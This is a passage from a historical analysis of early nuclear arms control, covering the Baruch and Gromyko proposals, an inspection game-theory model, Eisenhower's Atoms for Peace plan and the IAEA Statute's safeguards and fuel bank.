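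This weakens the protection in the seizure example. A state that captures an enrichment plant already has the kind of machinery it needs to purify denatured uranium. Denaturing would offer more protection in a country with a licensed power reactor but no enrichment plant, because the government would have to build an enrichment plant before it could purify the uranium.

Denaturing has worked much better for uranium than for plutonium. The statement did not name the isotopes, but uranium-238 is the obvious one to mix with uranium-235. Ordinary power-reactor fuel is denatured in this sense and cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment. Plutonium from used fuel still works in a weapon despite its unwanted isotopes.

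In a running power reactor, the uranium-238 in denatured uranium turns into plutonium. The board had wrongly claimed that such a reactor would simply use up its fuel. By the board's test, most of today's power reactors would probably count as dangerous. The authority would have had to run nearly the whole nuclear power industry, which is the kind of monopoly the board had wanted to avoid.

### How scarce uranium was

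The plan relied on two claims in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The first was that nobody could release atomic energy on a large scale without uranium. The second was that rich uranium deposits occurred only in very special geological conditions, so the authority would have a limited area to survey and control. The board thought these assumptions would hold for at least the next decade or two.

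The first claim has held up well. Thorium cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, so a reactor needs uranium to start turning thorium into bomb material. The board wanted to control thorium too, in case some uranium escaped its control. The board was too confident in dismissing fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun. It thought people might never reproduce fusion on earth, but the United States set off a large fusion explosion in 1952. That explosion needed a fission bomb to start the reaction, so fissile material was still essential.

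New discoveries disproved the geological claim within about a decade. Some people had doubted it from the start. Fred Searls, a mining engineer on Baruch's staff, told him that controlling all the sources would be difficult. The board had predicted that many new deposits would be found, but thought the rich ones would be confined to a manageable number of places.

The availability of ore in many more countries did a lot of damage to the plan. The board had hoped that firm control of raw materials and fissile products would make elaborate inspection unnecessary. But a government could now open a secret mine more easily, and the authority would have needed many more people to look for it. Ownership would then have required much of the intrusive searching it was supposed to replace.

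The legal argument, however, does not depend on uranium being scarce. If only an international body were allowed to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, any national plant that did either would still be a violation, and nobody would have to prove what it was for. There are far fewer of these plants than deposits of ore. The authority could still spread the plants among countries, and its inspectors would still need to understand them.

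The board's belief that nobody could hide the whole effort from the mine to the bomb is less secure. It had in mind plants like those at Oak Ridge, which were enormous and used huge amounts of electricity. The board thought enrichment plants would quite probably always be like this, but warned that this was "not a law of nature". Modern centrifuge plants are much smaller and use far less power, so they are easier to hide.

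### Sovereignty, cost and the authority's power

Under the plan, a foreign body would own a country's uranium, run factories inside its borders and have the right to send geologists to any region. The board replied that adequate inspection would be more intrusive, because it would put hundreds of foreigners into a single large plant and let them question local citizens, whereas the authority's staff would mostly stay in its own facilities. The board also thought the court procedure for suspected sites was limited enough for governments to accept. This is a reasonable answer to a government that accepts the need for strict control and is choosing between two forms of it, but the Soviet government objected to both forms.

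Some members of Acheson's committee had the opposite worry. Conant and Groves thought the draft put too little emphasis on inspection, and Conant considered free access for inspectors vital. Lilienthal agreed to changes, but the final text remained negative about inspection. McCloy asked whether the plan might help open up Soviet society. Acheson discouraged the idea because he did not think an agreement on atomic energy could resolve the basic political conflict with Moscow.

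The board left most questions of cost to the negotiators, including how to compensate mine owners and who would provide the initial funding. Some of its security measures would have been expensive. Plants would go where the strategic balance required them, and the authority might leave ore in the ground if the mine was too hard to audit. For the safe power reactors, the board suggested competitive bidding, which would favour countries with little coal, oil or water power.

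Mining interests lobbied Baruch against international ownership, and one executive told him it would upset wages and be very difficult to manage. John Hancock, a member of Baruch's team, argued that a country would not give up mines important to its economy just because they also produced uranium. The board had suggested leasing deposits, but this only partly met the objection because the authority would still have done the mining.

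The authority would also have been extremely powerful. It would have held the world's bomb material and run the only lawful laboratory for atomic weapons. The board's main safeguard was to leave as much work as possible to universities, companies and national institutes, whose experts could then judge what the authority was doing. The authority would also have recruited staff from many countries, and a United Nations body, perhaps the Security Council, would have overseen it roughly as congressional committees oversee American agencies.

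These checks had weaknesses. If the authority acted in favour of a permanent member of the Security Council, that member might be able to veto any attempt to correct it. Staff who learned bomb design at the authority's laboratory could take the knowledge home. The board defended weapons research on the grounds that leaving the subject unexplored would be more dangerous, but it did not explain how to stop the knowledge from spreading.

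The board told readers who found the plan too radical that it had looked at the alternatives and found "no tolerable answer". *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* treated the timing of the American handover as a separate matter, which would affect whether other governments accepted the plan but not whether it could work. But those two questions were hard to separate, because the plan could not work unless the Soviet Union joined.

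## Agreeing who disarms first and who can punish

International control would have to take effect in steps. Surveyors would have to find the uranium, an authority would have to take over the plants, and the United States would have to stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. A country that took its step early would be exposed until the others took theirs. In 1946 both the United States and the Soviet Union declared that they wanted to rid the world of atomic weapons, but they then spent most of the year arguing about the order of the steps and who could punish a country that cheated.

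### The staged plans of late 1945

Bush gave Byrnes the first detailed timetable in November 1945, and Zaidi and Dafoe describe its three stages. In the first, a United Nations agency would circulate scientific information and arrange free access to basic research. In the second, a United Nations inspectorate would start work while governments gradually exchanged information about raw materials and plants. They would share the most practical and secret know-how last, and promise to use it only for commerce. In the third stage, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses.

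Carrying out the plan in stages protected the United States, which could stop if the Soviet Union failed an early test. If Soviet officials had turned foreign scientists away, the Americans would have given away only some basic science. But the same timetable would have required the Soviet government to open its laboratories, and then its mines and plants, before it got the main benefit, which was the United States giving up its bombs.

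Byrnes had taken a hard line on the bomb until he found that it was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. He then adopted a version of Bush's plan, which Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky of the State Department redrafted for the Moscow conference of foreign ministers in December. They kept the stages but allowed work on each to begin before the previous one was complete. The Soviet Union could have hoped for benefits sooner, but the United States would have found it harder to use each stage as a test.

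The text Byrnes presented in Moscow left out key passages on the stages. Truman was upset, and Byrnes had to restore them. Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, but the Soviets insisted that it report to the Security Council, where they had a veto. They trusted the General Assembly even less because they thought it more favourable to the United States.

Byrnes had also done little to win over Congress before negotiating. In March 1946, Truman chose Baruch as his representative on the new commission, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. Truman also let Baruch shape the policy and soon regretted it.

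### The Baruch and Gromyko proposals

Baruch presented the American plan at the UNAEC's opening session on 14 June 1946. He kept the idea of an Atomic Development Authority but made three large changes. He left mining and refining to private industry, wanted punishments fixed in advance, and wanted no country to be able to veto them. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest he made these changes to protect business, to reduce the risk to the United States if the Soviets broke their word, and to avoid being a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

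Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft treaty that banned atomic weapons. He did not mention Baruch's plan directly, but the two proposals conflicted on almost every point.

| Issue | Baruch, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | A survey of raw materials and a working control system come first, American disarmament last | The ban and the destruction of bombs come first |
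| Ownership | An international authority owns or manages the dangerous plants; private firms mine and refine | Governments keep their own mines and plants |
| Inspection | International inspectors have a right of entry | A committee oversees compliance, with few stated powers |
| Veto | No country can veto punishment | The veto covers all atomic matters |
| Penalties | "Immediate, swift, and sure", possibly including atomic attack | Each country punishes violations under its own laws, as a "crime against humanity" |
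| Existing bombs | The United States disposes of them once control works, and can make more until then | Owners destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Baruch listed offences that he wanted the treaty to punish, including illegally possessing a bomb or bomb material, seizing one of the authority's plants, obstructing its staff, and running a dangerous project without a licence. Acheson's consultants had left open what would happen after a country seized the plants on its soil, and Baruch's list partly answered that question. But he could not say whose forces would carry out the punishment if the offender was a great power.

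Gromyko's scheme had a more obvious gap. If a government secretly built a bomb, its own courts would have to punish it.

### What each side would have exposed

If the Soviet Union had accepted Baruch's terms, foreign surveyors would first have recorded where its uranium and thorium were and how much it had. They would also have travelled through a country that outsiders rarely saw. American deposits were less secret, although a survey might have uncovered the covert American effort to buy up the world's best ore. The United States would still have had its bombs and could have made more.

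The Soviet Union would next have had to reveal its laboratories and unfinished reactor and give up an independent weapons programme. The United States would have begun to hand over its enrichment plants at Oak Ridge and its plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state. The United States would have stopped making bombs, disposed of its existing ones and given the authority all its technical knowledge only when the whole system was working.

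The United States could have withdrawn after the survey with all its bombs and a map of Soviet uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". The Soviet newspaper Pravda asked why the Americans should be allowed to keep making bombs during most of the transition. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, similarly objected that the Soviet Union had two cards to play, American ignorance of its technical progress and of its ore, and that Baruch was asking it "to reveal her only two cards immediately".

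Under Gromyko's terms, the United States would have had three months to destroy its bombs, while the Soviet Union had none to destroy. If outsiders had watched the destruction, they would have learned how few bombs there were, which even Truman did not know until 1947. American scientists would also have had to share information through a new committee. In return, the United States would have received a promise that no one could yet check. Summerscales reports that Americans feared the Soviet Union, or any other country, could go on developing weapons in secret.

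The Soviet Union's risk would have been harder to reverse. If the treaty collapsed, the United States could have made more bombs, because it would have kept its plants and experienced engineers, while foreigners would still have known where the Soviet Union's uranium was. But American forces were shrinking fast after the war, and officials relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of western Europe. Even a few months without it could have seemed dangerous to them.

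A fairer timetable would have had both sides take smaller steps at the same time. This was hard to arrange because they had different things to give up. Nobody could say how many bombs the United States should give up in return for the Soviet Union allowing a survey of the Urals, and each government had a reason to overvalue its own concessions.

### The argument over the veto

Baruch told the commission that no country should be able to use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the treaty, and made this his main public demand. Some of the sharpest criticism came from Americans. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would break down anyway, and the other countries would have to decide whether to fight. Wallace argued that any country could then take whatever action it thought necessary, including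 declaring war, so "the question of veto becomes meaningless".

This argument is persuasive for a violation by the United States or the Soviet Union, because no Security Council vote could have made it safe to attack either of them. Abolishing the veto might have helped against a smaller country with a powerful ally, and it would have given a collective response some legal authority. Those benefits were probably too small to justify making abolition a condition of the whole agreement.

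The Soviet government had a practical reason to keep the veto, since it expected to lose most votes. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised its delegation, wrote in 1946 that any international body controlling atomic energy would "in reality" probably be American. Without a veto, such a body could have accused the Soviet Union of a violation and lawfully authorised an attack on it. Even if the veto could not have prevented an attack, giving it up would have given the attack's organisers a legal justification.

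Zaidi and Dafoe argue that Baruch also made it difficult to compromise later by telling the American public that his position on the veto was essential.

### The vote of 1946 and the end of the commission

After the opening speeches, the commission divided into committees. Its Scientific and Technical Committee reported in the autumn that it had found no scientific reason to think effective control impossible. The political talks went badly. Wallace's criticisms became public in September, and Truman dismissed him that month after a quarrel over policy towards the Soviet Union. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, sounded conciliatory when he arrived in New York but then attacked the plan and Baruch personally in the General Assembly.

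Baruch pressed for a vote before the end of the year. On 30 December 1946, ten members of the UNAEC approved a report based largely on his plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but twelve countries took part and the Council had only eleven members in 1946. The UNAEC had twelve, the same eleven countries and Canada.

No member had a veto in the commission, so the report passed. It then went to the Security Council, which could not put it into effect over Soviet opposition. In March 1947 the Council sent the problem back to the commission.

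On 11 June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed an international control commission whose staff would regularly inspect mines and plants, check their accounts and investigate suspected violations. Governments would keep ownership of their atomic industries. A treaty banning the bomb would still come first, and the Security Council would still deal with offenders. The proposal was much more detailed than the vague committees of 1946, and in some ways it was closer to what the IAEA does now than to Baruch's plan.

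Most of the commission's members rejected the offer in the spring of 1948, for much the same reasons that Acheson's consultants had given against relying on inspection. The objections were reasonable, but the majority now required international ownership when it could have explored how much inspection the Soviets would accept. In the autumn of 1948 Soviet diplomats changed their position again and suggested that the ban and the control system take effect together. By then the dispute over ownership and the veto was enough to prevent an agreement.

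The commission had already admitted defeat in its third report, in May 1948. Sources give different dates for its end. According to Leneice Wu's 1972 study for Congress, also called *The Baruch Plan*, the General Assembly pressed for more discussions, which stopped in November 1949. Summerscales writes that the commission dissolved in 1949. The General Assembly formally dissolved it in January 1952 with resolution 502, which also created a Disarmament Commission to deal with atomic and conventional weapons together.

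### Why the negotiations failed

Historians have offered several explanations, and most of them are at least partly right.

Stalin's determination to have a bomb is probably the most important reason. Zaidi and Dafoe draw here on David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* and on Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*. After Hiroshima, Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet weapon. He did not seem to fear an arms race, and he thought he could catch up or compensate with larger conventional forces. He also opposed letting foreign missions into the country. Craig and Radchenko believe Gromyko's plan was propaganda, and perhaps also a way to learn more about the American programme.

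Holloway quotes Gromyko, who recalled forty years later that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb. Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. The second remark weakens the case for blaming Stalin alone, because his policy may have depended partly on what he expected from the Americans. Zaidi and Dafoe also acknowledge that the evidence about Soviet thinking is thinner than that about American thinking.

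Another explanation is that Baruch's changes were to blame. Summerscales writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report but rejected Baruch's plan immediately. Oppenheimer called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Baruch made agreement harder by insisting that no country could veto punishments. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Shane Maddock for the view that Baruch intended the plan as propaganda.

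But the original report would have faced the same main difficulty. Acheson's consultants also expected the United States to give up its bombs at the end, and they did not say when it should stop making them. A more tactful negotiator could have avoided some of the insults and perhaps the dispute over the veto, but the Soviet Union would still have had to open up to inspection first.

American officials were also reluctant to give up their monopoly. Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*, the history on which Zaidi and Dafoe rely most, takes its title from the belief that the bomb would give the United States power over other countries in peacetime. Many officials also thought the United States could stay ahead after the monopoly ended. Baruch and his team wanted an agreement only if it required no substantial American compromise. By mid-1946, in Zaidi and Dafoe's account, the administration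 had lost any hope of an agreement and was negotiating mainly to make sure the Soviet Union took the blame for the failure.

This reluctance explains why nobody in Washington seriously tried a more equal timetable, though Stalin might have rejected that too.

The quarrels with Moscow over Europe and Iran were meanwhile getting worse, and Truman's sudden end to wartime aid may have hardened Soviet attitudes. Historians disagree about how much the discovery of Soviet atomic espionage mattered, and Herken thinks it damaged American policy towards the Soviet Union less than some others believe. The quarrels with Moscow made every risk in the transition look larger, but even friendlier rivals would have faced the basic problem of who would go first.

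Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They doubt that clearer policymaking would have saved the negotiations. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as military parity between the two countries, far less conflict over Europe and Asia, or leaders who worried much more about the distant future. They also consider a Soviet Union willing to be the junior power. According to the historian Vladislav Zubok, this might have happened if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945 and left more accommodating successors.

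Their conclusion is convincing about Baruch's plan, since several governments would have had to change their policies for it to succeed. It is less certain that every possible agreement was hopeless. If Zubok is right, Stalin's death might have made a large difference, which would mean Soviet policy mattered more than the other causes. This can't be tested. A different American president seems less likely to have helped, since Craig and Radchenko think Truman began his presidency more willing to cooperate with Moscow than Roosevelt had been at the end of his.

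### A model of the inspection problem

Two governments in an arms race could both save money by agreeing on the balance of power that the race would produce and skipping the race. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat. A government can remove that fear by letting the other side inspect, so Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why governments so often refuse to do so.

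Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors learn more than whether a country is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base has no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. Inspection must reveal enough to deter cheating, which they call the transparency requirement. It must also reveal so little else that the inspecting country would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned, which they call the security requirement. If no level of inspection meets both, no agreement is possible.

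In their model, one country can try to build a weapon and the other watches it. Each attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If an attempt fails, the other country detects it with probability τ. The symbol δ is the weight a government gives to next year compared with this year. *G* is what the builder gains from success, compared with being caught and punished, and *S* is what both sides together save by avoiding a conflict or an arms race. Cheating does not pay if:

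δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the most the builder can expect to lose by cheating, since the agreement and its rewards end if the cheating succeeds or is detected.

The numbers in this example are invented. Peace between the United States and the Soviet Union is worth 10 points a year, and each year counts for 90 per cent of the one before, so the total is 100 points. If they race, the United States gets 55, the Soviet Union gets 40, and they waste 5. A Soviet attempt to build a bomb uses up 2 points and has a one in five chance of success each year. With a bomb, the Soviet Union could expect 70 points from a conflict.

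Suppose that without inspectors the United States has a 30 per cent chance of detecting a failed attempt. If the Soviet Union cheats for a year, it has a one in five chance of gaining 30 points. That chance is worth 5.4 points after discounting, or 3.4 after subtracting 2 points for the attempt itself. The United States can offer at most the 5 points saved by avoiding a race, worth 4.5 a year later. The Soviet Union would lose that benefit if it succeeded (20 per cent) or if it failed and was caught (24 per cent), an expected loss of about 2 points. The expected gain from cheating is larger than the expected loss, so there is no agreement. The chance of detection would have to rise to about 70 per cent to deter cheating.

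Suppose inspectors raise that chance to 80 per cent but also learn a little about Soviet defences. The United States could then expect 56 points from a conflict instead of 55, and the Soviet Union 39 instead of 40. The Soviet Union would no longer gain by cheating under inspection, because the temptation is about 3.6 points and the expected loss is about 3.8. The agreement must still give the United States at least 56 points, or it would do better to use what it has learned in a conflict. It must also give the Soviet Union at least what it could expect from expelling the inspectors and starting to build. A one in five chance of 70 points and a four in five chance of 40 are worth 46 points, and making the attempt a year earlier takes away about 2.2, which leaves about 43.8. Together the two countries need about 99.8 of the 100 points they have to share, so an agreement is just possible.

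If the same inspections also reveal where to bomb, the United States might expect 60 points from a conflict. The Soviet Union still needs 43.8, so together they need 103.8 points, and there are only 100. The agreement therefore fails, even though inspectors are as likely to catch a cheat as before. More inspectors would not help if they also revealed more targets.

### The Soviet survey

Coe and Vaynman do not discuss Baruch's plan, but Zaidi and Dafoe apply the idea to it. They find it hard to imagine any inspection that would have satisfied the United States without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. The survey of raw materials was an especially bad place to start. From it, the United States would have learned how much uranium the Soviet Union had, which is useful for estimating how many bombs it could make, but much less about whether anyone was making one. The United States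 would also have had this military information immediately, before full control of the plants began.

The survey therefore resembles the case in which the United States expects 60 points, with a lower chance of catching a cheat. Soviet officials had some reason to fear an attack. While only the United States had the bomb, several American generals favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting it. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to use atomic bombs on Soviet atomic facilities unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan. A list of mines and plants would have made such an attack easier.

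An American attack in 1946 was still unlikely. The United States had very few bombs, the public was tired of war, and many officials thought the Soviet programme was too far behind to need urgent action. But the Soviet Union could not rely on any of this lasting. A survey might even have changed those officials' minds by showing that the Soviet Union had more usable uranium than Groves believed.

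The United States had similar secrets. Inspectors who could count its bombs would have found that its main deterrent was very small. Britain had the same worry in the early 1930s, when it resisted inspection of its armed forces partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister responsible for the navy, spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". The appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* extends Coe and Vaynman's model so that both countries can build weapons and inspect each other. In this version, the countries reach no agreement if inspection is too dangerous for either one.

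Both governments later described the problem similarly. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA warned that more thorough inspection would reduce Soviet concealment but increase the risk of exposing American secrets. It judged that the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research, while the United States would gain more general information because Soviet society was closed. The CIA also wanted to prevent an early phase from exposing information reserved for a later one. Wallace had raised a similar concern on the Soviet Union's behalf. In 1959 the Soviet Union told the United Nations that inspection before complete disarmament could damage national security, and proposed that inspectors gain more access as countries disarmed further.

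The model leaves out several things that mattered in 1946. It assumes that both governments know the chances of success and the value of every outcome, whereas Groves and Bush disagreed widely about when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Its simplest version starts with a country that might arm, and barely covers how to persuade another country to give up weapons it already has. The model cannot show that Stalin would have accepted an agreement if inspection had been harmless, but it does explain why his refusal to admit inspectors was weak evidence that he intended to cheat.

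According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials misread Iraq's resistance to weapons inspections in the 1990s. Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors after the CIA had penetrated their teams, because he feared that visits to his palaces would help his enemies overthrow him. The Americans concluded that he was hiding weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

The infiltration of those teams also weakens the case for the obvious remedy, having a neutral body inspect and report only whether a country is complying. Skobeltsyn similarly feared that an international authority would really be American. Better sensors may reduce the need to send inspectors, but *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, a 2021 article on emerging technology and arms control, warns that they can also make espionage more effective.

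The two superpowers found a way round the problem in the 1987 treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but settled for much narrower access after realising that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The survey Baruch wanted would have been much harder to narrow in this way, because uranium might be anywhere in the country.

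## Offering nuclear technology in return for peaceful use

By the time Eisenhower took office in January 1953, the talks on international control had collapsed, and the Soviet Union and Britain had tested atomic bombs. American officials thought it was too late to verify that neither superpower was hiding weapons or fissile material. On 8 December 1953, Eisenhower proposed a much smaller plan to the United Nations General Assembly. In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* (Eisenhower, 1953), he asked the governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, to give some of their uranium and fissile material to a new international agency.

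The agency would guard this material in a bank that scientists would make "essentially immune to surprise seizure". Its more important job would be to distribute the material for medicine, farming and other peaceful uses, above all electricity for "the power-starved areas of the world". Eisenhower expected the first contributions to be small. He thought the plan's great virtue was that it could begin without an agreed system of worldwide inspection. Each government would choose what to hand over, and nobody would have to survey the Soviet Union first.

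### How the pool was meant to reduce weapons

*Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), a set of lecture notes, traces the speech to a report that a panel of consultants under Oppenheimer completed in January 1953. The panel feared that the Soviet Union would soon have enough bombs and aircraft to destroy 100 of the main American cities and industrial centres. According to Fischer's *History of the IAEA* (1997), the panel wanted both countries to limit their arsenals and bomber fleets until neither had to fear a sudden knockout blow. It also wanted the president to tell the public how serious the danger was. The first drafts of a speech along those lines were so bleak that Eisenhower looked for something more hopeful to add, and in September he apparently came up with the pool.

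According to Fischer's *Looking back*, written for the agency's thirtieth anniversary, the plan was for both superpowers to contribute nuclear material to the pool until neither had enough left for a decisive attack. In time they would also stop making new material, and the agency would monitor the halt.

A military stockpile shrinks only if a government gives away more than it makes. Eisenhower told the General Assembly that the American stockpile was growing daily, so small contributions would at most have slowed its growth. Any reduction would have depended mainly on the production freeze. To monitor the freeze, the agency would have needed inspectors at enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, which would have revived the old argument about inspection.

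The pool could also have increased the relative American lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States had 1,000 units of fissile material and the Soviet Union had 100. If the United States gave 30 units and the Soviet Union gave 10, they would have 970 and 90 left. The United States would have given three times as much, but its advantage would have grown from 10:1 to almost 11:1. Two days after the speech, Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the United States could give two or three times as much as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position.

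Historians have found other motives. The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, a confidential draft from 1956, credited the speech with countering a successful Soviet campaign for a ban on nuclear weapons and with expressing a genuine wish to help other countries. American companies feared losing reactor sales to Britain and Canada. Senator John Pastore warned that if the Soviet Union was first to bring atomic power to Asia, "we shall have lost the battle".

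Some historians see the speech mainly as propaganda that distracted attention from a military build-up. On 30 October 1953 Eisenhower had approved NSC 162/2, a US policy of treating nuclear weapons as available for use like other munitions. According to Fischer, the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960, and the Soviet arsenal from 50 to 1,700.

Those figures make it hard to believe that the pool ever constrained American military planning. Eisenhower may still have been sincere, since he privately told Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that his chief concern was finding a new approach to nuclear disarmament. He expected disarmament to be very slow.

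### The Soviet objection

On 27 April 1954 the Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, gave the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, a memorandum criticising the plan. It argued that small contributions would not reduce the material going into weapons. It also pointed out that power reactors produce weapon material as a by-product, so spreading them around the world would increase the supply.

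Molotov was right about the physics. Gerard Smith, one of Dulles's advisers, recalled having to explain to Dulles that Molotov was better informed. When the Soviets asked how the United States would stop the material from spreading, Smith and his colleagues could answer only that "ways could be found".

In May and July the Americans replied that the plan was not meant to control atomic weapons. They said it would start cooperation on peaceful uses, which might improve relations and make disarmament easier later. This was a retreat from the speech, in which one of Eisenhower's four stated aims was to reduce the destructive power of the world's atomic stockpiles.

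The Soviet Union had meanwhile insisted that the great powers first promise never to use nuclear weapons. The United States refused because it relied on those weapons to deter an attack, and announced that it would set up the agency with or without Soviet help. According to the State Department draft, the Soviet government took almost five months to answer. In September 1954 it said it would look at American ideas for preventing the misuse of reactor material, and on 29 November it agreed that talks on peaceful uses did not have to wait for the promise.

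The Soviet Union formally joined the negotiations on 18 July 1955. By then eight countries, all American allies or suppliers of uranium, were drafting the agency's rules. Staying out would have left the Soviet Union with no say in them. It also hoped to gain political influence and scientific contacts, and did not want the United States to dominate civilian atomic energy.

Molotov's technical objection still had no good answer. Experts from six countries met after the Geneva scientific conference that August to discuss safeguards, but neither superpower was ready to propose a system. In 1956 officials at the US Atomic Energy Commission admitted to themselves that promoting atomic energy and controlling it were contradictory aims. John Hall, who ran the commission's international division, considered whether the United States should abandon the policy but decided against it, partly because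 other suppliers would take over the market and might care less about weapons.

Hall's argument had some force, since Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union could all offer reactors. But the United States was pressing hardest to expand the market, so it could not assume that reactors would have spread as quickly without its efforts.

### What the IAEA Statute kept and dropped

The drafting group grew to twelve in February 1956, when the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India joined. A conference in New York approved the Statute, the IAEA's founding treaty, on 23 October 1956, and it came into force on 29 July 1957.

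| Issue | Plans of 1946 | Eisenhower's speech, 1953 | Statute, 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | An international authority owns or manages them | Governments keep them | Governments keep them |
| Fissile material | The authority holds it | Governments give some to a bank | The agency stores and distributes whatever governments offer |
| Inspection | The authority's staff run the plants and look for secret work | The plan can begin without a worldwide inspection system | Inspectors check projects that the agency supports, and others on request |
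| Surplus plutonium | It stays with the authority | Not mentioned | The agency can require a country it supervises to deposit what its reactors do not need |
| Punishment | Baruch wanted no veto | Not mentioned | The agency can impose limited sanctions and report to the Security Council, where the veto applies |

The only legal duty of a country that joined the IAEA was to pay its share of the costs. It had to accept inspectors only if it asked for them or received the agency's help. Even then, the agency had to ensure peaceful use only "so far as it is able", as quoted in International Information Programs' *International Atomic Energy Agency Fact Sheet*.

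Inspectors had strong rights in the places they were allowed to inspect. The Statute gave them access "at all times to all places and data" and to anyone who worked with safeguarded materials. The United States had taken this language from its own agreements with other countries.

India led the opposition to the agency's safeguards. Homi Bhabha objected to safeguards on natural uranium because countries with their own mines would escape them. He also opposed extending safeguards to each new generation of material. Under that rule, if a supplied reactor made plutonium that fuelled a second reactor, the second reactor's products would also come under safeguards. Bhabha said a country that accepted help at the start would never be free of inspection. He complained that the agency's power to demand surplus plutonium would let its governing board, "23 gentlemen in Vienna", dominate the countries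 it helped.

Bhabha had correctly described the rule's effect, and its supporters wanted that effect. Without the rule, a country could have used foreign help to build up a stock of plutonium and then put it beyond inspection. India had already obtained a phrase limiting the agency's rights to those "relevant to the project or arrangement", and France and Switzerland then worked out a compromise on surplus plutonium.

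Thailand, probably at American prompting, proposed adding a clause that would let any state ask the IAEA to apply safeguards to that state's own activities. Some delegates thought this was naive because no sensible government would ask. The clause later became a legal basis for the inspections that the NPT requires.

### The pool in practice

The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 to the IAEA and promised to match whatever other countries offered before July 1960. The Soviet Union pledged 50 kilograms and Britain 20. The IAEA later put the amount needed for one bomb at roughly 25 kilograms. By that measure, the American pledge was enough for about 200 bombs, the Soviet one for two, and the British one for less than one, assuming the uranium was highly enriched. Most of the American uranium was probably going to be low-enriched. During the same decade, the United States added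 about 17,500 warheads to its arsenal.

Fischer writes that, apart from tiny amounts, none of this material moved to the IAEA in Vienna, and the agency never built a store or recruited guards. Canada, India, Portugal, South Africa and Sri Lanka offered natural uranium, with much the same result. The IAEA did act as a go-between for a few reactors, including power reactors for Mexico and Yugoslavia, but the equipment and fuel went directly from the manufacturer to the buyer. Those two governments seem to have wanted the agency's name on the contract to avoid appearing to buy from a superpower.

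Most countries preferred to deal directly with the supplier rather than through the IAEA because it was simpler and quicker, and cost no more. Congress preferred this too, since it could choose who received American uranium and keep it away from Soviet allies. The IAEA also had no working safeguards system for its first few years. By the end of 1959 the United States had signed nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries. Sterling Cole, the agency's first director general and a former American congressman, complained that his own country was taking away the agency's work.

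The Soviet Union had made 26 such agreements by 1968. It did not send inspectors, but recipients had to promise peaceful use and return their used fuel. In one respect this protected better than inspection, because the plutonium left the country with the fuel.

Something like Eisenhower's plan eventually happened, but without the pool. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia converted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme into reactor fuel, which American power companies bought. This was about a hundred times the weight of uranium-235 that the United States had pledged in 1956. The two governments had already decided to cut their arsenals, so the sale gave them a safe and profitable use for material they no longer wanted.

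The IAEA now has a small fuel bank, at a metallurgical plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk in eastern Kazakhstan. It opened in 2019 with 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fill one large power reactor. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered the first 50 million dollars with money from the investor Warren Buffett, and governments paid most of the rest.

Unlike the 1953 pool, the bank is meant to reassure countries that a political quarrel will not leave their reactors without fuel, and so give them less reason to build enrichment plants. A country can buy from it only if it has lost its normal supply, cannot replace it on the market or from another government, and has its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. The country pays the market price and does not have to give up enrichment. No country is known to have used the bank so far, which might mean that the ordinary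 market works well. It is still unclear whether one reactor's worth of fuel would dissuade a government determined to have its own enrichment plant.

### India's CIRUS reactor

On 28 April 1956, ten days after the twelve countries finished their draft of the Statute, Canada agreed to supply India with a 40-megawatt research reactor called CIRUS. The United States sold India the heavy water for it. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them. A reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium, so India needed no enriched fuel from abroad.

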